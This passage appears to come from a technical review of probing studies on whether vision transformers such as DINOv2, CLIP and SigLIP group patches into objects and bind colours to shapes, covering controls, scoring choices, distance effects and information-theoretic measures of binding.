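A better option might be to give each image the object outlines from another image. The labels would keep the usual sizes and shapes of objects, and nearby patches would still often share an outline, but the outlines would be unrelated to what the image shows. Any success above the baseline would come from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main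 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two kinds of random control differed more in the spread of their results than in their averages. Researchers should therefore repeat a control rather than rely on one shuffle, and check whether the real score lies outside the range of the control scores.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information the network doesn't need for its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which networks were trained on data where a property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes sometimes predicted it anyway. A comparable test in vision would be to train a network only on images filled by a single object, then probe it on crowded scenes.

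### Separating training and test images

Researchers should split the data into training and test sets by image, not by pair. Suppose the training data include the pairs (wheel, door) and (door, bonnet) from one car, both labelled "same". A probe that has memorised these three patches could label (wheel, bonnet) correctly in the test data. Singal trained and tested on separate images. Li and colleagues do not state explicitly how they split theirs.

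A probe trained and tested on separate images can still learn rules about particular classes, such as sky. To test for this, a researcher could train the probe on furniture and vehicles and test it on animals. If the probe relies on a signal that marks objects in general, it should also work on animals.

The layer also needs to be chosen on separate data. The highest of 24 test scores will usually be a little too high, because chance helps determine which score comes out highest. The study of brain recordings avoids this by choosing the layer on a third set of data. The effect is probably small with as many test pairs as Li and colleagues presumably had.

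### Choosing a score

In ADE20K, 72.6% of pairs come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is 72.6% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on same-object pairs and its accuracy on different-object pairs, which gives that probe a score of 50%.

Balanced accuracy could differ substantially from the published accuracy. The probe on DINOv2-Large is 90.2% accurate, so it misclassifies 9.8% of pairs. If all of these were same-object pairs, the probe would be missing more than a third of all same-object pairs, and its balanced accuracy would be 82%. If all were different-object pairs, its balanced accuracy would be 93%. For MAE the range is wider, from 57% to 84%. The published accuracies do not show where in these ranges the networks fall.

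The AUC avoids the problem in another way, because it depends only on how the probe ranks pairs. Suppose two same-object pairs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two different-object pairs score 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is right about half of the pairs. But the same-object pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons between the two kinds of pair, so the AUC is 0.75, which reflects information that accuracy at this threshold misses. Singal's AUC of 0.54 for MAE is therefore clearer evidence of a weak signal than an accuracy of 76.3%, although it comes from one layer and a different collection of images.

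Neither measure checks whether the probe's probabilities are sensible. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a probe of a vision-language model chose the right answer from four options 66% of the time. But its average log loss, the same kind of error that description length adds up, was 1.307, which is worse than the 1.267 it would have scored by ignoring the activations and always using each answer's overall frequency as its probability.

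### A checklist for decoding claims

The table lists what a study should report before claiming that a network represents which patches belong together, and what the two main studies of the same-object signal provide.

| What to report | Li and colleagues | Singal |
|---|---|---|
| Results for several forms of probe | Five forms | Three forms |
| The same probe on an untrained network | No | No |
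| The same probe on raw pixels and positions | No | No |
| A control with random labels | No | No |
| Separate images for training and testing | Not spelled out | Yes |
| How many layers the study tried | All, reporting the best | One or four per network |
| A score that does not reward answering "different" | No, but gives the baseline | Yes |
| Repeated training of the probe | Not reported | Three runs |

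## Does the signal track objects, or nearness, likeness and class?

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, look alike and belong to the same class. A probe can therefore score well on the same-object task by detecting any of these properties, even if the network doesn't represent whole objects. Comparing the network with an untrained one would not reveal the problem, because the trained network may well have learned about surfaces and classes, and the probe could score higher by using that information.

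Weak cues can also combine into strong evidence. In the photographs Li and colleagues used, 27.4% of pairs share an object, or odds of 0.38 to 1. Suppose being close together multiplies these odds by 3 and being of the same class by 5. Closeness alone would raise the probability of a shared object to 53%, and class alone to 65%. If the two cues are independent, a pair with both has a probability of 85%. A probe that combined several such cues could look much like a detector of whole objects.

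### Rules based on distance and similarity

Li and colleagues compared their probe with simple rules, one of which answers "same" when two patches are closer than a threshold distance. This rule is right for 77.16% of pairs, 4.6 points better than always answering "different". The best probe on DINOv2-Large gains 17.6 points over the same baseline, so the distance rule achieves about a quarter of that gain.

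It is unclear which distance the paper means. Its wording refers to the distance between patch embeddings, which would make the rule a measure of likeness. But the paper also says that the rule captures statistics of the dataset, which fits distance in the image better. If the distance is spatial, then the trained probe, which reached only 76.3% on MAE, did slightly worse than a rule based on distance in the image alone. MAE presumably encodes where each patch is, since it has to reconstruct missing parts of the image. The probe would then have failed to use even that information, and its low score would be weaker evidence about whether MAE represents objects.

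Two other rules, which apply a threshold to the cosine similarity or the dot product of the two activations, performed worse than the trained probe. However, their published formulas have the same minus sign as the attention-based probe's formula, so greater similarity makes "same" less likely. If the experiment used the formulas as written, the scores for these baselines are too low.

Each rule also tests only one cue. A stronger baseline would give a small classifier the distance between the patches, their similarity and their predicted classes together. If the trained probe outperformed that classifier, these cues could not explain the difference.

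### How the signal falls with distance

In a preprint, Singal reasoned that if a network represents a whole object, a probe should link any two of the object's patches equally well, however far apart they are.

He trained probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large and tested them on pairs of patches from the same object. Patches can be farther apart in large objects than in small ones, so he compared pairs only within bands of similar object size. The table gives the average probability of "same" for DINOv3 on ADE20K, with sizes and distances measured in patches.

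| Distance | Object size 8–16 | Object size 16–32 | Object size 32–64 | Object size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The probability falls with distance in much the same way for objects of every size, so Singal concludes that distance is what matters. The bottom rows of the table are less reliable. An object of at most 16 patches can contain two patches 15 apart only if it is extremely thin or visible in separate pieces, so at long distances the columns compare rather different kinds of object. There are also few such pairs.

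He describes the fall with an exponential curve:

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly the curve falls, and c is the value at which it levels off. The part of the curve above c shrinks to 37% of its starting value at a distance of λ and to 14% at 2λ.

On COCO, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. Singal does not report the value of a for this fit. If the nearest pairs were 2 patches apart on average, a would be about 0.37, and the curve would give 0.58 at 5 patches and 0.49 at 10. At 10 patches, the probe would therefore rate "different" as slightly more likely than "same" for two patches of one object.

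CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ about 7.6 and c about 0.42. MAE had almost no signal to measure. The fall also appeared with three kinds of probe, though its size varied a good deal: a full quadratic one, one that weights the products of matching entries, and a small neural network. In DINOv3, the drop from pairs less than 4 patches apart to pairs more than 15 apart was 0.19 with the quadratic probe and 0.44 with the neural network. Singal therefore treats the existence of a limited range, which he calls a "spatial horizon", as a property of the representation, but not any particular value of λ.

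### The missing comparison

Singal is not surprised by the fall with distance, because nearby patches tend to have similar features. He gives more weight to the level where the fall stops, because he thinks distant patches of the same object are still linked more often than nearness can explain.

To judge this, we need to know how the probe treats patches of different objects at the same distance. If it gave distant pairs from different objects an average probability of 0.10, a floor of 0.43 for same-object pairs would be strong evidence that it can tell which distant patches belong together. If it gave those pairs 0.43 as well, it would not separate them from same-object pairs on average. The curve covers only same-object pairs, so it doesn't show which case holds.

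The training pairs are a further problem, because Singal does not describe balancing the distances of same-object and different-object pairs. Pairs from different objects are usually farther apart, so a probe that can use position will learn to classify distant pairs as "different" more readily. This would make the curve fall even if the network's information about objects were just as good at long range.

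For example, suppose two patches of one object always produce evidence that favours "same" by 9 to 1. If 80% of nearby training pairs share an object, the odds for a nearby pair are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. If only 20% of distant training pairs do, the odds for a distant pair are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The probability falls by 28 points although the evidence is equally strong. All three kinds of probe learned from pairs chosen in the same way, so their agreement does not rule out this explanation.

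In the two-dot experiment, students were slightly more reluctant to answer "same" when the dots were far apart, but no worse at telling same-object pairs from different-object pairs. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* reports that they correctly answered "same" for 92% of nearby pairs on one object and 90% of distant ones. They also wrongly answered "same" for fewer of the distant different-object pairs, 9% compared with 11% of nearby ones. A measure of sensitivity that takes both kinds of pair into account was almost identical at the two distances (2.79 and 2.84), so the small drop for same-object pairs is not evidence that grouping weakens with distance.

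People responded more slowly when dots on the same object were farther apart. They were also slower when the dots fell on parts with different textures, or when the image contained several objects of one category. People see whole objects despite these effects, so an effect of distance, likeness or class on a network's signal does not by itself show that the network fails to represent whole objects.

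Singal could settle much of this by calculating the AUC separately at each distance. A general bias against answering "same" for distant pairs doesn't affect how pairs at the same distance rank against one another. If the AUC also fell with distance, the limited range would be real.

### Large objects, parts and occlusion

Other results in the preprint fit a signal of limited range. The probe correctly classified a steadily smaller share of same-object pairs for larger objects, from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. The patches in a 4-patch object are usually all close together, while many pairs in a large object are too far apart for the signal to be strong. The largest objects are also the hardest for a network to represent as wholes. The same bias against joining distant patches could also contribute to the lower share for large objects.

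The probe also grouped a part with its whole, such as the handle of a mug with the rest of the mug, as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. This is some evidence that likeness is not the only cue, because a part can look quite different from the rest of the object. Nearness could still explain the result, because a handle is close to the rest of its mug. Singal gives no figures.

Objects that ADE20K marks as partly hidden at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. When he compared objects of equal size, the difference shrank to 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. He attributes the original difference to the fact that partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. But his own results show that larger objects bind worse, so their size should have produced the opposite difference.

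If the null result holds, it is slight evidence against a purely local signal, which one might expect to weaken when something interrupts an object's surface. But the visible parts of a partly hidden object can still touch. A more direct test would use only objects whose visible parts do not touch, such as the deer in one photograph whose separate regions Li and colleagues' probe joined.

### Two objects of the same class

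Singal also compared how often the probe correctly classified two objects as different when they belonged to the same class and when they belonged to different classes. At the layer where the effect was largest, the rate was lower for same-class pairs by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was 12.6 points after matching the pairs on distance, and 13.1 after matching them on size.

A rule based only on class would reject most pairs from different classes and hardly any from the same class, so the gap between the two rates would be much larger than 13 points. If the probe rejects 90% of pairs from different classes, a 13-point gap means it still rejects 77% of pairs from the same class. It must therefore use something besides class, though that could be nearness or surface detail rather than a record of individual objects.

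A rule based on cosine similarity had a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal takes this as evidence that the trained probe reads a relation beyond the overlap of features. But the gap measures mistakes, so the trained probe's larger gap means that class affects its errors more than it affects those of the cosine rule. We would expect this if training had increased the weight the probe gives to class. A less accurate rule may also have a smaller gap because it makes more errors of every kind.

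On COCO the gap was 10.5 points, and it rose to 27.8 for objects of fewer than 24 patches. The probe looked best on these small objects, where it recognised almost all same-object pairs. It seems to do this partly by joining patches of neighbouring objects of the same class, such as two people in a crowd.

Singal suggests that the floor in his curve comes from class, because the floor and the class gap tended to rise and fall together across four layers. He calls this analysis exploratory. In DINOv2, he found the largest class gap (13.5 points) about halfway up the network and the smallest (4.0) at the last layer. This conflicts with an earlier result from Li and colleagues, who found that grouping by class became stronger towards the top on their image of identical cars.

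The difference may come from the images, since two objects of one class in an ordinary photograph rarely look identical. The fitted floor is also hard to trust in late layers. At DINOv2's last layer, λ was 15.7 patches, so the curve completes only about two-thirds of its fall by 17 patches, and the floor is mostly an extrapolation.

### Identical blobs with broken outlines

Photographs mix all these cues, so Tartaglini and Lepori tested the probe on artificial images that remove some of them. Each image contained two copies of one randomly shaped blob, in the same colour and only 5 to 12 pixels apart. The probe cannot use likeness or class to tell the blobs apart, because every patch of one blob has a near-identical counterpart in the other.

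They trained a quadratic probe on intact images and then tested it on new images of three kinds:

- **Intact:** both blobs keep their smooth outlines.
- **Rotated:** each patch that contains part of a blob stays in place but turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that the pieces of the outline no longer join up.
- **Relocated:** the patches of the blobs swap places with one another but keep their orientation, so they still occupy the same region.

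They repeated the test with pairs of identical open curves. The table gives the best accuracy across layers for five of their seven networks. The "broken" columns give the higher of the scores for the two kinds of scrambled image.

| Network | Blobs, intact (%) | Blobs, broken (%) | Curves, intact (%) | Curves, broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
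| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| Supervised (16-pixel patches) | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| CLIP (16-pixel patches) | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |

Breaking the outline reduced accuracy in every network, which Tartaglini and Lepori take as evidence that the signal depends partly on continuous contours. Some of the loss may instead occur because the probe never saw scrambled images in training and because moving border patches into the middle of a blob scatters bits of background across it. Training a second probe on scrambled images would show how much of the loss comes from their unfamiliarity.

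DINOv2 kept about three-quarters of its lead over the baseline after the blobs had lost their outlines. The baseline is to always give the more common answer, which would be right for 50.1% of pairs. Tartaglini and Lepori attribute the remaining accuracy to other cues, including proximity, although they had placed the blobs close together so that nearness alone would not solve the task.

Nearness could still explain much of the probe's accuracy. Suppose each blob were a block of four by four patches and the two blocks stood side by side with no gap. Of the 496 possible pairs of patches, 240 would lie within one block and 256 would have a patch in each. A rule that answers "same" for patches no more than 3.2 apart would be right on 220 of the pairs within a block and 182 of the pairs across blocks, for an accuracy of 81%. That is close to the scores for broken blobs, which range from 81.3%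 to 87.3%. Real blobs vary in size and shape, so a researcher would have to apply the rule to the actual images to find out how much of the accuracy nearness leaves unexplained.

MAE did worst on photographs but scored highest on intact blobs, so a probe of this form can read grouping from MAE when position and outline are enough. DINOv2's lead on photographs may come largely from information about object class, which helps to join a dog's black head to its white body. That would support the view that the signal combines local grouping with class. This explanation is a guess, however, because the two tests used networks of different sizes and probes trained on different images.

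### Pairs matched for spacing and class

Other experiments control for nearness in photographs. In the two-dot test, the researchers matched the distances between dots on the same object and dots on different objects, so distance could not reveal the answer. A small neural network trained on about 30,000 pairs placed in the same way still reached 89.0% with DINOv2's activations, so nearness alone cannot account for the same-object signal. Class might account for much of it, because the two objects could belong to different classes.

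*Objects as Addresses* controlled for class and nearness. Both points in every pair lay on objects of the same category in the same photograph, and same-object and different-object pairs were equally common at each distance and direction. For instance, if one pair joined a zebra's shoulder to a point four patches to its right on the same zebra, the comparison included a pair with the same spacing and direction across two zebras. Before this matching, distance alone could distinguish same-object from different-object pairs on COCO with an AUC of 0.79, but afterwards it performed at chance.

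The cosine similarity of two activations then reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks. Much of the success of similarity in ordinary tests must therefore come from nearness and class. However, comparisons based on queries and keys inside selected attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81. The researchers used labelled objects to choose these heads, but they tested the heads on other images and trained no probe. The value vectors in the same heads indicated an object's category better than they indicated which individual object a patch belonged to.

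Patches of one individual also tended to attend to a common region, whose average position the researchers call the attention address. In photographs of several people, they compared two different body parts of one person with the same two parts taken from different people, again matching the spacing. The addresses in one DINOv2 attention head separated these pairs with an AUC of 0.935. A head and a torso don't look alike, and everyone in the photograph belongs to the same class, so neither likeness nor class can explain this result.

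Exact copies of a zebra pasted into one image also received separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it, while the other copy's address barely changed. This happened in layer 10 of 12, although Li and colleagues' probe had merged identical cars near the top of a larger DINOv2 network. Both results can be right. Two patches with equal queries in a given head would attend to the same places, so the zebras' different addresses require different queries, and therefore different activations. Li and colleagues' probe may have merged the cars because it learned from ordinary photographs to give more weight to class.

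Matching the spacing still leaves one spatial cue. Two objects of the same class are often on opposite sides of a photograph, so pairs that span both objects will cross the middle more often than pairs within one object. A head that only separated left from right would therefore score above chance. The moving zebra makes such a simple rule unlikely, but repeating the matched test on images cropped to put both objects on the same side would rule it out more firmly.

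These results are hard to explain if networks represent only local coherence and class. They do not establish that the signal covers a whole object, because a single average over all spacings can hide a decline at long range. They also apply only to particular heads, so they do not show what Li and colleagues' trained probe detects.

### Near parts of two objects and far parts of one

A test that sets the cues against each other could separate the remaining explanations. Suppose an image shows two identical buses, one behind the other and facing the same way. The front and rear of the first bus are 20 patches apart, while its rear is only 2 patches from the front of the second. A researcher could compare two pairs:

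- the front and rear of the first bus
- the rear of the first bus and the front of the second.

Both pairs consist of a front and a rear, with the same appearance and class. The first pair belongs to one object, while the second belongs to two different objects but is closer together. A probe that reads local coherence plus class should score the second pair higher, whereas one that reads a signal for whole objects should score the first higher.

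Repeating the test with shorter buses would show whether a whole-object signal has a limited range. With buses 5 patches long, the two ends of one bus are still farther apart than the neighbouring ends of two buses, so a probe that relied on nearness would still make the same mistake. A probe that read a whole-object signal of limited range should choose correctly for short buses and start to fail as they get longer.

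The researcher would have to match the probe's training pairs for distance, so that the probe did not learn to reject distant pairs. The researcher should also vary the gap between the buses. Even if the signal links only neighbouring patches, a process that follows those links from patch to patch, as Adeli and colleagues' spreading model does, could still recover a whole bus. That process would be most likely to spread from one bus into the next when they touch.

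## Do co-active features settle which features belong together?

A network could link the right patches of every bus (grouping) and still not represent which bus is red and which is blue (assignment). The co-activation view's simple rule for assignment is that features active together belong together. Whether this rule works depends on how far a list of active features determines which colour goes with which bus.

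### The bit that features leave open

The feature code, F, is a list with a 1 for every feature that a scene contains and a 0 for every feature it lacks, always in the same order. The object code, O, is the same kind of list for whole combinations of features.

| Scene | F: red, blue, square, circle | O: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
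| Red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Any calculation that uses only F, such as counting co-activations across an image, gives the same result for both scenes. All six pairs of features are active together in each scene, so replacing every image of the first kind with one of the second would not change any co-activation count. This would be true even with a perfect sparse autoencoder, free of the artefacts described earlier.

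If the two scenes are equally common, someone who knows F must still guess between them, so the missing information is H(O|F) = 1 bit. This amount grows quickly with the number of possible objects. If a scene could contain any subset of the four combinations, seven scenes would have all four features. If those seven were equally common, the missing information would be log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits.

This argument doesn't apply to counting co-active features at single patches, as long as each patch shows only one object, because red and square then share a patch in one scene and not in the other. But a network often has to combine its patches into a summary, and whether the summary preserves these pairs depends on how the network combines the patches.

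### Sums and products

Networks combine vectors mostly by adding them. Attention forms a weighted sum of value vectors, and many systems summarise an image by averaging its patch tokens. Suppose each object covers one patch, and the patch's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The totals for the two scenes are:

(red + square) + (blue + circle)

(red + circle) + (blue + square)

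These totals are equal, so no probe, however large, could use the total to tell the scenes apart. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the same limit with a duck on top of a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top.

Multiplying colour by shape before adding avoids the problem. Let red and square be +1, and blue and circle −1:

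| Scene | Sum of colour + shape | Sum of colour × shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1 + 1) + (−1 − 1) = 0 | (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 |
| Red circle and blue square | (1 − 1) + (−1 + 1) = 0 | (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −2 |

*Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) gives a general reason why products appear here. It proves that if a system represents a set by the sum of its members, any binding operation that respects those sums must be multilinear, meaning linear in each input separately. Multiplication is multilinear, so doubling "red" doubles "red × square". It doesn't double "red + square", so addition isn't multilinear.

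A system can also multiply long vectors entry by entry. *Learning and generalization of compositional representations of visual scenes* (2023) describes scenes of coloured digits in this way. Each colour, digit and position has its own random vector of 1,000 entries, all +1 or −1. The vector for an object is the product of its features' vectors, and the vector for a scene is the sum over its objects. To find the shape of the red object in our example, one would multiply the scene vector by "red" again. Every entry of "red" squared is 1, so this gives

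red × (red × square + blue × circle) = square + (red × blue × circle)

The last term looks like random noise, so the result resembles "square" far more than "circle".

Multiplying features can still fail to preserve which ones belong together if the system multiplies too few at a time. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* gives the example of a little star and a red star, encoded as (little × star) + (red × star). This equals (little + red) × star, which could equally describe a single little red star. Multiplying all of each object's features together before adding the objects would distinguish the two cases.

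A sum can sometimes show which features belong together. If the red square covers ten patches and the blue circle only five, the total contains ten parts each of red and square and five parts each of blue and circle, so the matching amounts identify the pairs. Location can also identify them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe networks that apply one matrix to the first item and another to the second before adding them. If a vision network did this for left and right, its total would contain "red on the left" and "square on the left", and swapping the colours would change the total.

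Reading such a total would still require a quadratic probe, because finding a red square means checking whether red and square are on the same side, which a weighted sum cannot do.

Trained networks seem to use sums at one level but not at another. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. On one set of animal scenes, such sums accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, compared with 53% for a random baseline. The researchers could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On simple coloured shapes, probes then read the edited scene correctly about 98% of the time.

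A sum of object vectors preserves which features belong together only if the vector for "red square" contains something beyond "red" plus "square". According to Uselis and colleagues, CLIP's object vectors contain such an extra part, but it differs for each combination, so CLIP seems to learn each combination separately. They also trained small transformers from scratch. When the training data covered enough combinations, these transformers could handle new ones, and their object vectors depended on products of features.

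Evidence from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leans towards shared features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* compared the pattern of similarities between the model's object representations with two idealised patterns. The correlation was 0.93 with the pattern expected if a red square resembles a red circle, and 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination is unrelated to the others. Representations of red objects could strongly resemble each other and still have a smaller part that depends on the combination.

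### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues turned the argument into a measurement. For a representation Z, such as the CLS token, they define binding information as the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about the object code:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Binding information can be well above zero even if Z contains no pairs, because the features alone rule out many objects. Suppose there are four equally likely scenes: the two with red and blue, and the same two with green and yellow instead. H(O) is then 2 bits. A network that represents only the features can distinguish the red and blue scenes from the green and yellow ones. That gives it 1 of the 2 bits, so it scores 50% without binding any features together.

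The conditional version counts only what the features leave open:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

To see why this holds, split the information that Z carries about both codes into two steps, first the features and then whatever remains about the objects:

I(O, F; Z) = I(F; Z) + I(O; Z | F)

The objects in a scene determine its features, so F adds no information once O is known. The left-hand side therefore equals I(O; Z), and subtracting I(F; Z) from both sides gives the formula. In the example with four scenes, the formula correctly gives the network 1 − 1 = 0 bits of conditional binding information.

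Researchers cannot calculate H(O|Z) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss L is never lower than H(O|Z), as in Pimentel and colleagues' analysis. H(O) − L is therefore a lower bound on binding information. The bound is too low by D = L − H(O|Z), which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones.

An object code can have dozens of entries, so Huang and colleagues predict them one at a time. For each possible object, the probe receives Z and the true answers for all objects earlier in the list. The earlier answers keep the count of bits accurate. For example, if every image contains 18 objects and the earlier answers already include 18 that are present, all later entries must be 0. Without those answers, the count would include uncertainty that doesn't exist.

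### Eighteen objects in an image

For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues created a dataset called ColorShape. Its 8 colours and 8 shapes make 64 possible objects. Each image uses 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes, and shows 18 of their 36 combinations at random places without overlap. Every chosen colour and shape appears at least once.

The researchers made the images themselves, so they could calculate the entropies exactly. The test images draw on 131 feature codes, none of which appear in the training images, so H(F) = log₂ 131 = 7.0 bits. For each feature code, there are about 8.06 billion ways to choose the 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits and brings H(O) to 39.9 bits. A perfect list of features would supply 17.5% of the binding information and leave 32.9 bits undetermined, compared with one bit in the scene with two objects.

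The probes were trained on 39,200 images, using the last layer of DINOv2-Large. The deep probe is a four-layer neural network, and the attention probe takes the patch tokens as input.

| Representation and probe | Loss on objects (bits) | Binding information (%) | Beyond the features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token, linear | 34.2 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| CLS token, quadratic | 22.0 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| CLS token, deep | 20.6 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
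| Patch tokens, attention | 3.1 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The linear probe recovers 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits, or 14.3% of the total. But the quadratic probe shows that the CLS token holds at least 5.4 bits about the features. Subtracting these leaves 0.3 bits, or 0.8% of the 32.9 bits that depend on the pairs. A probe can therefore seem to recover objects when it mostly recovers features. A perfect list of features would give 17.5% of the total, more than the linear probe recovers.

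The 0.8% figure is probably too low, though, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information that a quadratic probe found from the object information that a linear probe found. A linear probe recovers only 2.6 bits about the features. Using linear probes for both leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%.

The linear probe's accuracy also suggests that it detects some feature pairs. A guesser who knew only a scene's features and the earlier answers could rule out 28 of the 64 objects. By tracking how many objects remained, it would correctly judge about 21 of the other 36 on average, for an overall accuracy of 77%. The linear probe reached 82%. Features therefore explain much, but not nearly all, of its apparent success at finding objects.

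### How a product can find a pair

The quadratic probe did almost as well as the deep one, which has about 46 times as many weights. So most of the binding information these probes can read from the CLS token is available through products of pairs of its entries.

To learn more about those products, Huang and colleagues trained a version whose weights are partly shared. Every object of one colour uses the same matrix U, and every object of one shape uses the same matrix V. The score for a red square is then

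(U_red x) · (V_square x) + b

where x is the CLS token together with the earlier answers. This version has a sixth as many weights, but its loss was only 2.4 bits higher (24.4 compared with 22.0).

Such a probe could work by comparing tags. Suppose the CLS token stores every feature with a tag for the object it came from, (1, 0) for the left-hand object and (0, 1) for the right-hand one. If the red object is on the left, U_red x gives (1, 0). If the square is also on the left, V_square x gives (1, 0) too, and the dot product is 1. The circle is on the right, so V_circle x gives (0, 1), and its dot product with red's tag is 0. Without the tags, x would just be the sum of red, blue, square and circle, so a red square with a blue circle would get the same score as a red circle with a blue square.

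The result is consistent with a code that reuses "red" for every red object, as Greff and colleagues think a network should. But it doesn't show that the network uses such a code, because a probe of this form could also read a code with a separate unit for each combination of features. All 64 objects appeared in the training images, so the probe could have learned each of them. A stronger test would leave red squares out of the training images and then look for them with the matrices for red and for square.

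### What the patch tokens add

The attention probe recovers far more than any probe of the CLS token. It looks for each possible object in three steps:

1. Compute a query vector from the answers for the earlier objects.
2. Score every patch token against the query, as in ordinary attention, and take the weighted average of the tokens.
3. Apply a quadratic probe to the average.

When the object was in the image, the largest weight almost always fell on one of its own patches.

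The 94.1% result shows that DINOv2 has kept nearly all the pairs up to its last layer, but not that it worked them out. Processing cannot add information, so the pairs must already have been in the image. Each object in these images also has its own region, and a patch inside a red square is red before the network processes it.

The probe itself may also do some of the binding. It selects a place and then checks which colour and shape are there, roughly as focused attention does in Treisman's theory. Running the same probe on raw pixels and on an untrained network would show how much of its success comes from this procedure, but the patch-grouping studies lack these controls.

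The gap between the CLS token and the patch tokens is easier to interpret because both come from the same layer of the same network. It shows that the pairs are much easier to read from the patch tokens than from the CLS token, where the network has condensed them into one vector.

### Swapped pairs in cluttered images

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) found a similar gap with a test much closer to the two scenes at the start. They used SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. Each image contains a small target, either a circle or an upright triangle, in red, yellow or purple. Between 10 and 50 other objects surround it, some with the target's colour and others with its shape. The probe classifies the target as one of the six combinations of colour and shape.

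One test pairs each image with versions in which the target swaps its colour, its shape or both with another object. The swap changes the right answer but not the number of objects of each colour and each shape. A probe succeeds when it is right about both images in a pair. Random guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time (1/6 × 1/6). A probe that only counted colours and shapes would never succeed, because it would give both images the same answer.

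| What the probe reads | Right about both images (%) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2 |
| Average of all patch tokens | 3.5 |
| Patch tokens weighted by learned attention | 93.5 |
| Patch tokens at the target's true location | 99.3 |

When the target appeared alone, every version was right at least 99.6% of the time, so the failures in cluttered images were not due to unfamiliar colours or shapes.

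The probe that read the average seemed to rely on counting. When the number of distractors with the target's shape rose from one to three, its accuracy on single images rose by 28.4 points. When the extra distractors instead had the other possible target shape, its accuracy fell by 24.9 points. A researcher who tested it only on single images with extra distractors that shared the target's shape could easily have concluded that it recognised the target.

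Averaging weakens the signal from a small object. If a change affects M of N patch tokens, the average moves only M/N as far as those tokens do. The target here is 14 pixels wide, the same as a patch, so it overlaps at most 4 of the 729 patches, or about 0.5%. Dozens of other objects also affect the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how much a representation varied when they replaced the distractors, then divided that by how much it changed when they altered the target. The ratio was between 7 and 15 for the summaries but about 0.3 for the attention probe.

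They found the same order in photographs, with smaller differences. Each pair of questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. With a summary vector, the probe answered both questions correctly about 4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when it was given only the questions. When the question determined which patches the probe attended to, it answered both correctly 17.0% of the time. With the true location, it reached only 33.0%, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

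The tests differ too much to compare SigLIP's summary directly with DINOv2's CLS token, in which Huang and colleagues found a substantial number of pairs. SigLIP's summary looks worse in these results, but Michalkiewicz and colleagues used a tiny target and a small probe trained on only 6,000 images, and the probe also had to identify the target. The summary could contain pairs that this probe could not learn to read.

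### More features, hidden objects and photographs

Huang and colleagues also measured how binding changes with scene difficulty. In these experiments, they joined the CLS token to the average of the patch tokens, so the results apply to summaries, not the full set of patches.

First, they varied the number of colours and the number of shapes from 1 to 7 each, using CLIP. When all 7 colours and 7 shapes are present, knowing the features still leaves 47.7 bits of uncertainty about which colours go with which shapes. The share of this information that the probe recovered fell as scenes became more complex, but much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features, because the maximum number of objects also grew, from 2 with two colours and two shapes to 24 with seven of each. Crowding could explain some of the fall.

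They then tested DINOv2-Large on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Lowering the camera makes objects in front hide more of those behind them.

| Camera height | Conditional binding information (bits) | Share of the maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|
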